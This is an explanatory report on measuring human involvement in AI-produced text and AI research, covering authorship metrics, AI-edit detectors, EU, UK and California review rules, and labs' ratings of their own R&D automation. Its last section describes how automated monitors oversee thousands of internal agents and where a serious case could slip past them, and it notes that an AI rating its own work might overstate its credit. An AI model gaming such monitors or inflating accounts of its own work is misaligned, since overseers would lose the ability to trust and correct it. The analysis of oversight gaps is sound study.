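- x is the human input, such as a prompt, and y is the AI's output.
- p(y) is the probability that the model would produce exactly this output with no input, and p(y | x) is the probability that it would do so given the input.
- I(y) = −log p(y) is the information in the output, or how surprising it is.
- I(y | x) = −log p(y | x) is the surprise that remains once the input is known.
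- I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x) is the part of the surprise that the input explains.

Suppose a model would write a certain short sentence once in 1,024 attempts without the prompt and once in 64 with it. The sentence contains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, of which log₂ 64 = 6 bits remain unexplained after the prompt. The prompt accounts for the other 4 bits, so the human contribution is φ = 4/10, or 40%.

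To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 texts from each of four fields: research abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Language models then polished the full text or wrote a new one from a summary, the title or, except for poems, just the subject. The scores generally fell in that order, as they should. They also fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title, and when the researchers made its word choices more random. Telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing had little effect.

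Human annotators compared 1,000 pairs of examples and agreed with the measure, φ, about which had the larger human contribution in 97.4% of them. Agreement was easier because the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The result shows that φ can rank clear cases, but not that a score of 40% means anything by itself.

In real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to put a story into the second person scored 92.86%, and a request for a 50-word description of a half-elephant, half-mouse animal scored 16.14%. The high score is reasonable if the user wrote the story, but the formula counts any text the user pastes in as human input, even if it was copied from a novel or another AI. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend the direct calculation only where the input is available and reliable.

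Under φ, every detail in a prompt that makes the output more predictable counts as a contribution, but the Copyright Office gives the user no authorship for a prompt alone. The two also differ on editing, because φ covers only what happens until the AI produces its output. Reports (a), (b) and (c) began with the same prompt and draft, so they have the same φ, even though the consultant rewrote (b). Xie and colleagues themselves warn that human editing, selection and compilation may matter for copyright.

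They also offer a version for texts whose history is unknown. It estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text:

φ̂ = (I(y) + N log τ) / I(y)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The method assumes that a plausible prompt would give the tokens a geometric mean probability of at least τ. If the ten-bit sentence has five tokens and τ is 0.5, a plausible prompt leaves at most 5 bits unexplained, so the estimated minimum is 50%. The actual prompt gave only 40% because it made the sentence less likely than the threshold requires. The "minimum" therefore depends heavily on τ, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.65 for one model and 0.7 for another.

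Surprise is also a poor guide to quality. If someone inserts an absurd sales figure that no model would have written, the text becomes less predictable and its estimated human contribution rises.

### Detecting AI edits

Detectors also work from the finished text, but they look for signs of AI. Most classify a text as either human or AI, which works poorly for texts that mix the two. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish human writing to different degrees, then ran existing detectors on it. The detectors often flagged minimally polished text as AI-generated and had trouble telling light polishing from heavy. A student who asked a chatbot only to fix her commas could therefore face the same accusation as one who had it write the whole essay.

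*EditLens* (2025), by Thai, Emi and colleagues, tries to measure how much AI has edited a text. The researchers compared human texts with AI-edited versions and calculated how much each version differed from the original. They then trained a model to predict the size of that difference from the edited version alone. The model reached an F1 score of 94.7% when sorting texts into two classes and 90.4% when sorting them into human, AI and mixed. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which sells AI detectors.

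F1 combines precision, the share of texts placed in a class that belong there, with recall, the share of texts belonging to the class that the detector finds. A detector with a score of 90.4% could therefore wrongly accuse more or less than 9.6% of human authors. A university would need to know the actual share before using the detector in a disciplinary case.

*EditLens* grades how much an AI changed a person's text, whereas the consultant in report (b) changed an AI's text. A score in the middle of the scale suggests that both a person and an AI took part, but it cannot show which of them wrote the first version, so Amazon could not use it to enforce its rule.

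### One figure against a whole page

Suppose page six of the heat-pump report is 400 words long and gives sales growth as 12% a year, when the figure in the source is 1.2%. The client is deciding whether to build a factory. The market would double in about six years at 12% growth, but would take about 58 years at 1.2%.

The consultant finds the page dull and replaces 240 of its 400 words, but leaves the incorrect 12% figure. A colleague working from the same draft looks up the source and corrects the figure to 1.2%, changing nothing else. She has changed 60% of the words and he has changed 0.25%. Her version is better written, but its error could lead the client to build a factory without enough customers to support it.

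Most of the methods above either rank her version higher or don't distinguish the two. She may own copyright in her new sentences, but he gets none for the correction, because a growth rate is a fact. Under Amazon's definitions both pages are AI-generated, and φ is the same for both because the prompt and the draft were the same. A firm that recorded the percentage of words changed would conclude that she was far more involved.

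Even the correct figure does not prove that the colleague was careful, since he may have checked only that number. The thorough check in report (c), meanwhile, changed nothing. Editing rates are therefore weak evidence of review. The amount of editing also does not determine who is responsible for the page. If the consultant sends her version, she is responsible for the 12% however many words she replaced.

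## Reviewed: what rules ask of the reviewer

Several rules reduce an organisation's duties once a person has reviewed an AI system's output. After such a review, a newspaper in the European Union may publish an AI-written article without an AI label, and a clinic in California may leave a notice out of a message to a patient. A bank that involves a person in its lending decisions may avoid the EU's restrictions on automated decisions. These concessions can be worth money, so it matters how much checking they require.

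### The EU's exemption for published text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems in their work. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. This includes text that a person wrote and an AI changed.

The duty to disclose does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation also "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. Article 50(4) has no such exemption for deep fakes, meaning AI-made images, sound or video that could pass for real. An editor who has checked a synthetic video of a minister must still disclose that it is artificial.

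The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, interpret "public interest" broadly to include politics, health, environmental protection, consumer safety and any economic development that may be a subject of public debate. But text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The Commission gives a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations as one example of text outside the rule.

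The heat-pump report therefore needs no label as long as only the client receives it. If the firm puts it on its website, as in case (e), it probably needs one, since home heating is a subject of public debate. The duty falls on the firm, not the consultant, because the Commission does not treat employees who follow their employer's instructions as deployers. A firm that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

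### What counts as a review

The European Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that control in practice.

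The guidelines also exclude spelling and grammar checks, the mere existence of an editorial policy, automated review, and cursory approval "without substantive engagement". For example, a website does not qualify if a second AI system reviews and edits its AI-generated articles and a human editor then corrects the grammar.

If the firm published all five versions of the heat-pump report, version (c) would qualify for the exemption, provided the firm took editorial responsibility for it. Versions (a), (d) and (e) would not, because nobody examined the text. The manager's ability to stop the agent in (d) doesn't count as examining what it wrote. Version (b) would qualify only if the consultant also checked the facts while she rewrote the prose. The eleven approvals she gave in an hour would all fail the Commission's test.

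Commentators often describe the required review as "substantive", but Article 50(4) itself requires only "a process" of review. The Commission introduced "substantive" in its guidelines, to describe the reviewer's engagement. The law firm Stephenson Harwood rephrased this as "substantive human review", and *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, calls the standard substantive. Both summarise the guidelines fairly. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a publisher facing a fine could argue that the Act requires less.

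The guidelines also leave a gap, because the Act accepts either human review or editorial control. The Commission expects a human reviewer to know the subject and a person with editorial control to have authority over the text. On a literal reading, a junior analyst who understands heat pumps but cannot stop publication could carry out a human review, and an editor-in-chief who can stop publication but knows nothing about heat pumps could exercise editorial control. Each would lack one of the conditions for a substantive review. The Commission's examples are even looser. In one, an official approves a public safety warning before an agency sends it out, but the Commission doesn't mention what the official knows or checks.

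The European Commission (2026) had asked for less in a draft published in May. The draft did not make fact-checking a minimum for human review or explicitly exclude automated review. It did require reviewers to have relevant "competence", which the final version changed to "knowledge".

The final version also added that the exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change to the text after an editor has signed it off. Suppose the consultant checks and approves report (c), then asks the model to cut it from ten pages to four. The model could drop the sentence explaining that a growth figure covers only one country. Because she reviewed only the longer text, the shorter one needs either a new review or a label. The Commission doesn't explain how large a change must be to count as substantive. Automatically correcting commas after sign-off is probably harmless, but rephrasing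 a paragraph might not be.

### The records that regulators can ask for

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) sets out how organisations can show that they comply. Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media law may rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories need a policy for human review or editorial control. It must give the name, role and public contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the measures and staff devoted to review.

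The final code explicitly does not require signatories to document the review of any individual text, though they may record more about the nature of a review. The first draft was stricter. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of that draft, describes logs that identified the human reviewer and the date of approval.

Under the guidelines, an editorial policy does not show that anyone reviewed a particular article, but the code requires a signatory to keep only a policy, an overview and a name. Suppose a regulator asks whether anyone checked the wrong growth rate on page six of the published heat-pump report. The firm could produce its policy, the name of the responsible director and a statement that two analysts review its publications, even if nobody had opened the file.

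Signing the code still has advantages. The European Commission promises that authorities will focus on whether signatories have implemented the code's measures, while other organisations may face more requests for information. The Commission assessed the code on 8 July and found it adequate. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission added that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A regulator may therefore look beyond the policy, and a signatory may have no other evidence of compliance.

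The abandoned logs would have solved only part of the problem. Each of the consultant's eleven hurried approvals would carry her name and a date, as would an approval she gave after an afternoon of checking. A log of when she opened and approved each file would at least have shown how quickly she worked.

### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

Data protection regulators faced the problem of nominal review earlier, in decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal is a typical example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards. For contract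 and consent, these include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

Because of the word "solely", organisations might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's national data protection regulators responded in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as oversight.

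These guidelines set a higher standard for a single reviewer than the Commission's guidelines on published text do. The same person needs both competence and authority, so an organisation cannot pair an expert who has no power with a manager who has no expertise. The data protection regulators also expect an organisation's impact assessment, which analyses the risks of its data processing, to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. Like the overview in the code of practice, this record describes the process and need not cover each decision.

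The Court of Justice considered the role of credit scores in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

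The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the lender generally did not have one. The judgment therefore makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to an employee of another organization.

It does not set a test for whether that employee reviewed the case properly. A loan officer who refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores may be following the score without thinking, or she may have examined each file and found that the score was usually right. The Court did not say what rate of agreement would show that a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and no rate alone could show which of these the officer did.

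The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts meaningful involvement into statute, though fewer legal consequences now depend on it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister may specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

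British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. A British lender therefore has less to gain from a token reviewer than a German one. If the reviewer's involvement turns out not to be meaningful, the decision can usually still be lawful, but the lender must give the applicant these safeguards.

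### A licensed reader and a page with traces

California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, applies to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

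A licence is easier to verify than the "relevant knowledge" that the Commission asks for, because anyone can look it up. But a licence covers a whole profession, and the law does not require the reviewer to know the patient or open the medical record. The law pairs "read" with "reviewed", which suggests that reading alone is not enough, though it defines neither word. Suppose an AI-written message tells a patient to take 50 milligrams of a drug when the prescription is for 5. A doctor could read the whole message and find it clear, but she would have to compare it with the prescription to find the error.

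English-language Wikipedia has no practical way to learn how its volunteers worked, so it looks for signs in the text. Since August 2025, its administrators have been able to delete an AI-generated page without the usual discussion if the page contains signs that "any reasonable human review" would have removed. These include phrases addressed to the person who prompted the AI, such as an offer to expand the article, references to works that do not exist, and nonsensical citations, such as a source published two years before the event it supposedly describes.

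Wikipedia's rule relies on signs in the page itself, so it can be applied without honest declarations or records. If the heat-pump report were a Wikipedia page and still contained a remark about the model's last training update, an administrator could reasonably conclude that nobody had read it. The 12% growth rate would give no such sign. An author could also pass by deleting the telltale phrases and testing the links without checking a single claim. The rule can therefore detect a missing or very poor review, but it cannot confirm that a page was reviewed.

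### The requirements compared

The table shows how each set of rules, together with the official guidance described above, addresses the four conditions for a substantive review, as well as responsibility and records.

| | AI Act, Article 50(4) | GDPR, Article 22 | UK Act of 2025 | California's AB 3030 | Wikipedia's deletion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Relevant knowledge and professional judgement, for human review | Competence to change the decision | Not specified | A healthcare licence or certificate | Not specified |
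| Information | Enough to check the facts, by implication | All the relevant data | Not specified | The message itself | Not specified |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Authority to change the result | To approve, alter or reject, for editorial control | Authority to change the decision | Not specified, though involvement must be "meaningful" | Not specified | Not specified |
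| Named responsibility | A person, function or organisation with public contact details | The organisation; no named reviewer | The organisation; no named reviewer | No named reviewer | None |
| Records | For signatories of the code, an overview of measures and staff, but no log of each review | The degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment | Not specified in the definition | None for the review | None; administrators examine the page |

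None of these rules sets a minimum review time. Legislators have good reason not to, since two minutes may be enough for a storm warning and far too little for a ten-page market report. But time is the condition an organisation can most easily cut without anyone noticing. If an employer doubles the number of texts a reviewer has to approve, she keeps her qualifications and formal authority but has less time for each text.

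Regulators can use the code of practice to check indirectly whether signatories review their texts. Signatories must describe the staff they assign to review, and a regulator can count the texts they publish. Suppose a website publishes 1,000 AI-generated articles a month and has two reviewers who each work 150 hours a month. That leaves 18 minutes per article, including time for meetings and email. If each article contains a dozen figures, the regulator would have reason to doubt that the reviewers check every figure. This calculation would not show which articles went unchecked, and it would work only if signatories reported their staffing honestly.

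### The incentive to claim a review

Publishers have commercial reasons to avoid AI labels. Jones Walker mention industry research, cited by the advertising body IAB, which reportedly found that disclosing generative AI use substantially reduced clicks on advertisements. The effect on news articles may be smaller. On 3 August 2026, the day after the labelling duty took effect, a trade journal for search marketers published *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026), which described four ways publishers might qualify for an exemption.

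The website with 1,000 articles a month can label them all, have people check them properly, or have someone glance at each one for two minutes and claim the exemption. At an hour per article, proper checks would take 1,000 hours a month and nearly seven full-time reviewers. Two-minute checks would take about 33 hours. Claiming the exemption after such a brief check breaks the rules as the Commission reads them, but readers would see unlabelled articles in either case.

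The threat of a fine works against this temptation, and anyone may complain to the authorities. But a reader who sees no label doesn't learn that the publisher is relying on an exemption. To have a reason to complain, she would have to suspect both that an AI wrote the article and that nobody checked it.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Readers can learn from an AI label how a text was produced, but not whether it is accurate or who will answer for its errors. When someone takes editorial responsibility, readers at least know who that is and how to contact them. Labels also become less useful if they appear on everything. If a newspaper had to mark every article that an AI had translated or summarised, its readers would soon stop noticing the mark, even on the few articles that nobody had checked.

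The exemption can also encourage better work. If every AI-written text needed a label regardless of review, a publisher would gain nothing under Article 50(4) by checking it. The exemption gives the publisher of the heat-pump report a reason to let the consultant spend an afternoon checking the sources.

In June 2026, EBU (2026), which represents public broadcasters, asked the Commission to take account of the strict editorial standards and human responsibility under which media companies already work. ACT's *Joint Letter on AI Transparency and Labelling Guidelines* (2026), on behalf of audio and audiovisual media associations, warned that parts of the draft guidelines could be disproportionate and counterproductive. Both addressed labelling in general, and EBU's main requests were about deep fakes and the timing of disclosure.

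Lindahl Nyrud and Carlén (2026), lawyers for the Norwegian and Swedish journalists' unions, went further, arguing that the exemption did not require detailed regulation of editorial processes and that the law should presume editorial control at certain outlets that are legally responsible for what they publish. This would keep regulators out of newsrooms, which is important when the regulator belongs to a government that the newsroom reports on. The code's lighter route for media companies is a step towards such a presumption.

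But a presumption would treat an outlet's legal status as evidence about its articles. Legal responsibility encourages editors to check what might get them sued. Editors will probably read carefully an article that accuses a named manufacturer of fraud, but they have less legal reason to check a growth rate for the heat-pump market, because an error there wouldn't defame anyone.

The strongest objection to the exemption in Article 50(4) is that review cannot change a text's origin. According to the European Commission's code of practice, disclosure is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A reader who wants to know whether a person wrote an editorial still wants to know after someone has checked its facts, but the exemption allows the publisher to withhold the answer.

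An incomplete system of labels may also mislead readers. Research on misinformation warnings has found that when some false content carries a warning, people may find content without one more credible, which Jones Walker describe as an "implied truth effect". If AI labels work the same way, an unlabelled article would gain credibility whether a person wrote it, a person carefully checked it or a publisher falsely claimed a review. Nobody has shown that AI labels have this effect, and a warning that a claim is false is much stronger than a notice that AI wrote it.

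On balance, the exemption is defensible where the review is real. Its main weakness is that regulators and readers have little evidence of whether it is. Publishers could avoid much of the problem by disclosing AI authorship and human review separately, for example by stating that an AI wrote the article and that a named editor checked its figures against the sources. The code doesn't prevent this, but a publisher who can omit the label has little commercial reason to disclose that an AI wrote the article.

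## Supervised or autonomous: how AI laboratories rate their own research

AI companies now use their own systems to research and develop the next ones. Few outsiders can watch this work, so most of what the public knows about human involvement in it comes from the companies' own ratings. The difficult cases lie between supervised and autonomous. An agent may spend a day writing code, running experiments and summarising the results, and how that work is classified depends on what a person did during and after that day.

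### Epoch AI's six levels

The research organisation Epoch AI proposed a scale for this kind of work in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026. The title refers to O*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy and the tasks in each. O*NET is too coarse for AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

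Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote a new list of over sixty tasks in six categories, based on a literature review and brainstorming. The "Run" category, for example, includes watching training runs, rescuing those that go wrong, and keeping large computer clusters healthy and the service to users stable. They split a task into parts if AI would plausibly take over those parts at very different times.

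They then rated each task by how far they think current AI automates it:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | The whole task |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of write-ups | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
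| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

On this scale, the heat-pump report in (c), which the consultant checked and approved, is at level 4. The unread report in (a) and the unwatched one in (e) are at level 5. Case (d) is probably at level 5 too, because the manager can stop the agent but doesn't approve what it sends. The scale therefore separates (a) from (c), which the REAL rating cannot do. But the eleven reports that the consultant approved in an hour are also at level 4. If she hadn't clicked to approve them, they would have been at level 5, although their quality would have been no worse.

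The levels also combine who made the output with who checked it, on the assumption that people check less as the AI does more. At level 2 a person reviews everything, at level 3 the rubric doesn't mention review, and at level 4 the person approves. Suppose an agent carries out an experiment from a one-sentence request, and a researcher then spends two days rerunning it and reading every line of code. The agent's part fits level 4, and the researcher's is closer to level 2. A rater would probably choose level 4, and the rating would not reflect the researcher's two days of checking.

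Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that others develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks. A fixed list of tasks is also limited because it is based on how people do research. People write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems may not need memos if they can share results in other ways. Future systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, and the list would miss them.

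### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic applied these levels to its own work in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measurement is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

Epoch AI rated types of task by what its researchers think AI can do. Anthropic rated work that its staff and agents had actually done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including messages on the chat service Slack and other documents. Anthropic's own models then did the rating. The results for August were:

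- Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February.
- Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work (level 3 or above).
- Claude worked fully autonomously (level 5) in none of the areas measured.

More than 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, and less than 10% was at levels 0 to 2.

News reports quickly blurred these categories. In *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Infobae described the 90% figure as the share of tasks in which Claude takes part in some way, but that share could be higher because AI also takes part at levels 1 and 2. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. A reader could easily take these for separate shares, but they must overlap because they add up to 116%.

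The meaning of 26% also depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose that in a week agents lead six one-hour tasks and people closely direct four ten-hour tasks. Agents then lead 60% of the tasks but 13% of the hours. Mint reports the 26% as a share of "work" without giving the weights, so its readers cannot tell whether it is closer to a share of tasks or a share of hours.

If each task counts equally, agents' share can rise without anyone handing over a task. Suppose people direct 100 experiments in February and 100 in August, but by August agents also run 35 small experiments that nobody would have thought worth running before. Agents then lead 35 of 135 experiments, or 26%. People still direct as many experiments as before, but they now have 35 more results to check.

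The boundary between levels 3 and 4 could also exaggerate a change. A researcher who used to give an agent five instructions during a task may now give it one at the start. This modest change in how she works could move the whole task from "collaborates" to "leads". The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that it probably reflects a real shift towards delegation, but it does not measure how much control people gave up.

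Work records, like the chat transcripts in Anthropic's Economic Index, can leave out checks that led to no changes. They also leave out hallway conversations, so a task that a person directed closely might look as though Claude led it.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the limits Anthropic acknowledges include the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Claude might give itself too much credit, for instance by treating an agent's confident summary as proof that the agent did the work. It might also credit people for decisions they only confirmed. Anthropic could check the ratings by asking the people who did a sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's answers. Agreement would show that the levels are clear, though staff and Claude could both be wrong about how carefully anyone had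 checked the work.

Whether any work counts as level 5 depends partly on the definition. Epoch AI defines level 5 as a task completed with "little or no human involvement". In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, the AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. An agent that receives a problem from a researcher and does everything else unsupervised could reach level 5 under Epoch AI's definition, but not under the version Mint describes, because a person chose the problem.

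The finding also depends on how well people supervise at level 4, since a task that someone approves without reading still counts as led rather than autonomous. Outsiders can't tell how much research people still control without knowing how many of the approvals in the 26% were substantive.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases

According to Anthropic's figures on oversight, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month.

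Divided evenly, that is about 45 decisions per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds. A person following ten agents would face a new decision every eight seconds. Even at that pace, 30,000 agents would need 3,000 people on watch at all times. Nobody can supervise this much activity the way an operator watched an undersea vehicle.

Most of the monitoring is automated. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system checks the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people.

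People therefore see 50 of every 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both figures cover the same transcripts, the system examines between 50 and 100 million a week, and people see about one in every one to two million. The figures may not match exactly, though, because a billion decisions a month would then mean only two to five decisions per transcript, which is few for an agent.

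Human review can be thorough even if it covers only 0.05% of cases. At an hour each, 50 cases would take little more than one full-time job. The risk is that the automated steps that choose the 50 will rank a serious case too low, and no person will see it.

The figures also don't show why people see 50 cases a week. Perhaps only about 50 deserve a person's attention, or perhaps the staff have time for only 50. If the number of agents doubles and people still see 50 cases a week, the limit is probably the staff's time.

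Anthropic judges its oversight by three measures, which Infobae lists as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Coverage is how much of the agents' activity the monitors examine, latency is how long they take, and escalation rate is how much they pass on for further review. A monitor could score well on all three and still miss most of what it should catch, for example if it examined every action within seconds and passed on a steady number of cases that were all harmless. Even 100% coverage doesn't show that the software understood what it examined.

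This monitoring is also separate from the supervision in level 4. Monitors look for harmful or forbidden behaviour, including behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The supervisor at level 4 is the researcher who assigned the task, and she has to judge whether the result is right. Suppose she asks an agent to compare two training methods, and the agent accidentally gives one of them twice as much data. A monitor would have no reason to block the agent, because it broke no rule. Only someone who examined the experiment would find that the comparison was unfair.

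The 0.05% is therefore not the share of research that people review. Anthropic's monitoring figures don't measure that share, which could be much higher if researchers read most of what their agents produce. There are signs that human review is under strain. Claude now writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review has become the slowest step in software development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

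### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI describes its progress in automating research by the size of the job an AI system can do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in early September (Ghaffary), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

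The term "intern" suggests a supervised junior employee but doesn't specify how close the supervision is. A system that needs a correction every hour (level 3 on Epoch AI's scale) and one that needs a single approval at the end (level 4) could both finish a three-day task under human direction.

OpenAI's figures on intervention are more informative because they count something people did, whereas "leads" is a rater's judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

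The figure leaves out tasks that failed. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 60, 35 of them with human help. People intervened in 58% of the successful tasks. Agents completed the other 25 alone, which is 42% of the successful tasks but only 25% of those attempted.

Intervention also differs from review. A researcher may correct an agent during one task but never read its final report, then leave it alone during another and check every number afterward. Only the first task counts as having human intervention, although the second was checked more thoroughly. A falling intervention rate could therefore mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them.

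The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI can't show which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the AI R&D work it measured, and OpenAI's "over half" is a share of successful tasks of a certain length. Both companies could use the same agents in the same way and still publish these two numbers.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text and requires no judgement about people's roles. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8 (lower is better). Developers could compare these numbers more easily than levels of autonomy, provided they used the same test. But perplexity measures how good the model is, so it would be the same whether people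 or agents had done the research behind it.

### METR's outside assessment

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, produced the most detailed outside account of AI research inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) evaluates whether the company's progress has sped up and how much of the change is due to AI.

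METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, which is also very uncertain, but is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. If the pace exactly doubled and the causes add up, it would have increased by a factor of 1.2 without the use of AI.

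METR's estimate measures speed, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%. A company could double its pace with every task at level 2 if AI assistance saved its researchers enough time. It could also let agents lead a quarter of its work and barely speed up, if that quarter had not been delaying the rest.

The interviews address human involvement more directly. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. This is consistent with Anthropic's index, which has no level 5 work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's warning that there are "some signs" fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. But "with AI assistance" could describe anything from level 2 to level 4, so the interviews can't be used to check where Claude drew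 the line between collaborating and leading.

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR called this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report on similar grounds, including its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

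Readers cannot check most of METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and could share its main conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

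Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. This argument is reasonable for research methods but less convincing for information about human involvement, such as how many hours researchers spend checking agents' results, which would do little to help a competitor.

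METR's work still has much of what a substantive review needs. Its staff have evaluated AI models for years, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, and saw data that no outsider had seen. The technical documentation for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Access to the additional data let METR include unreleased models, which raised the figure to 1.9 on Anthropic's benchmark index.

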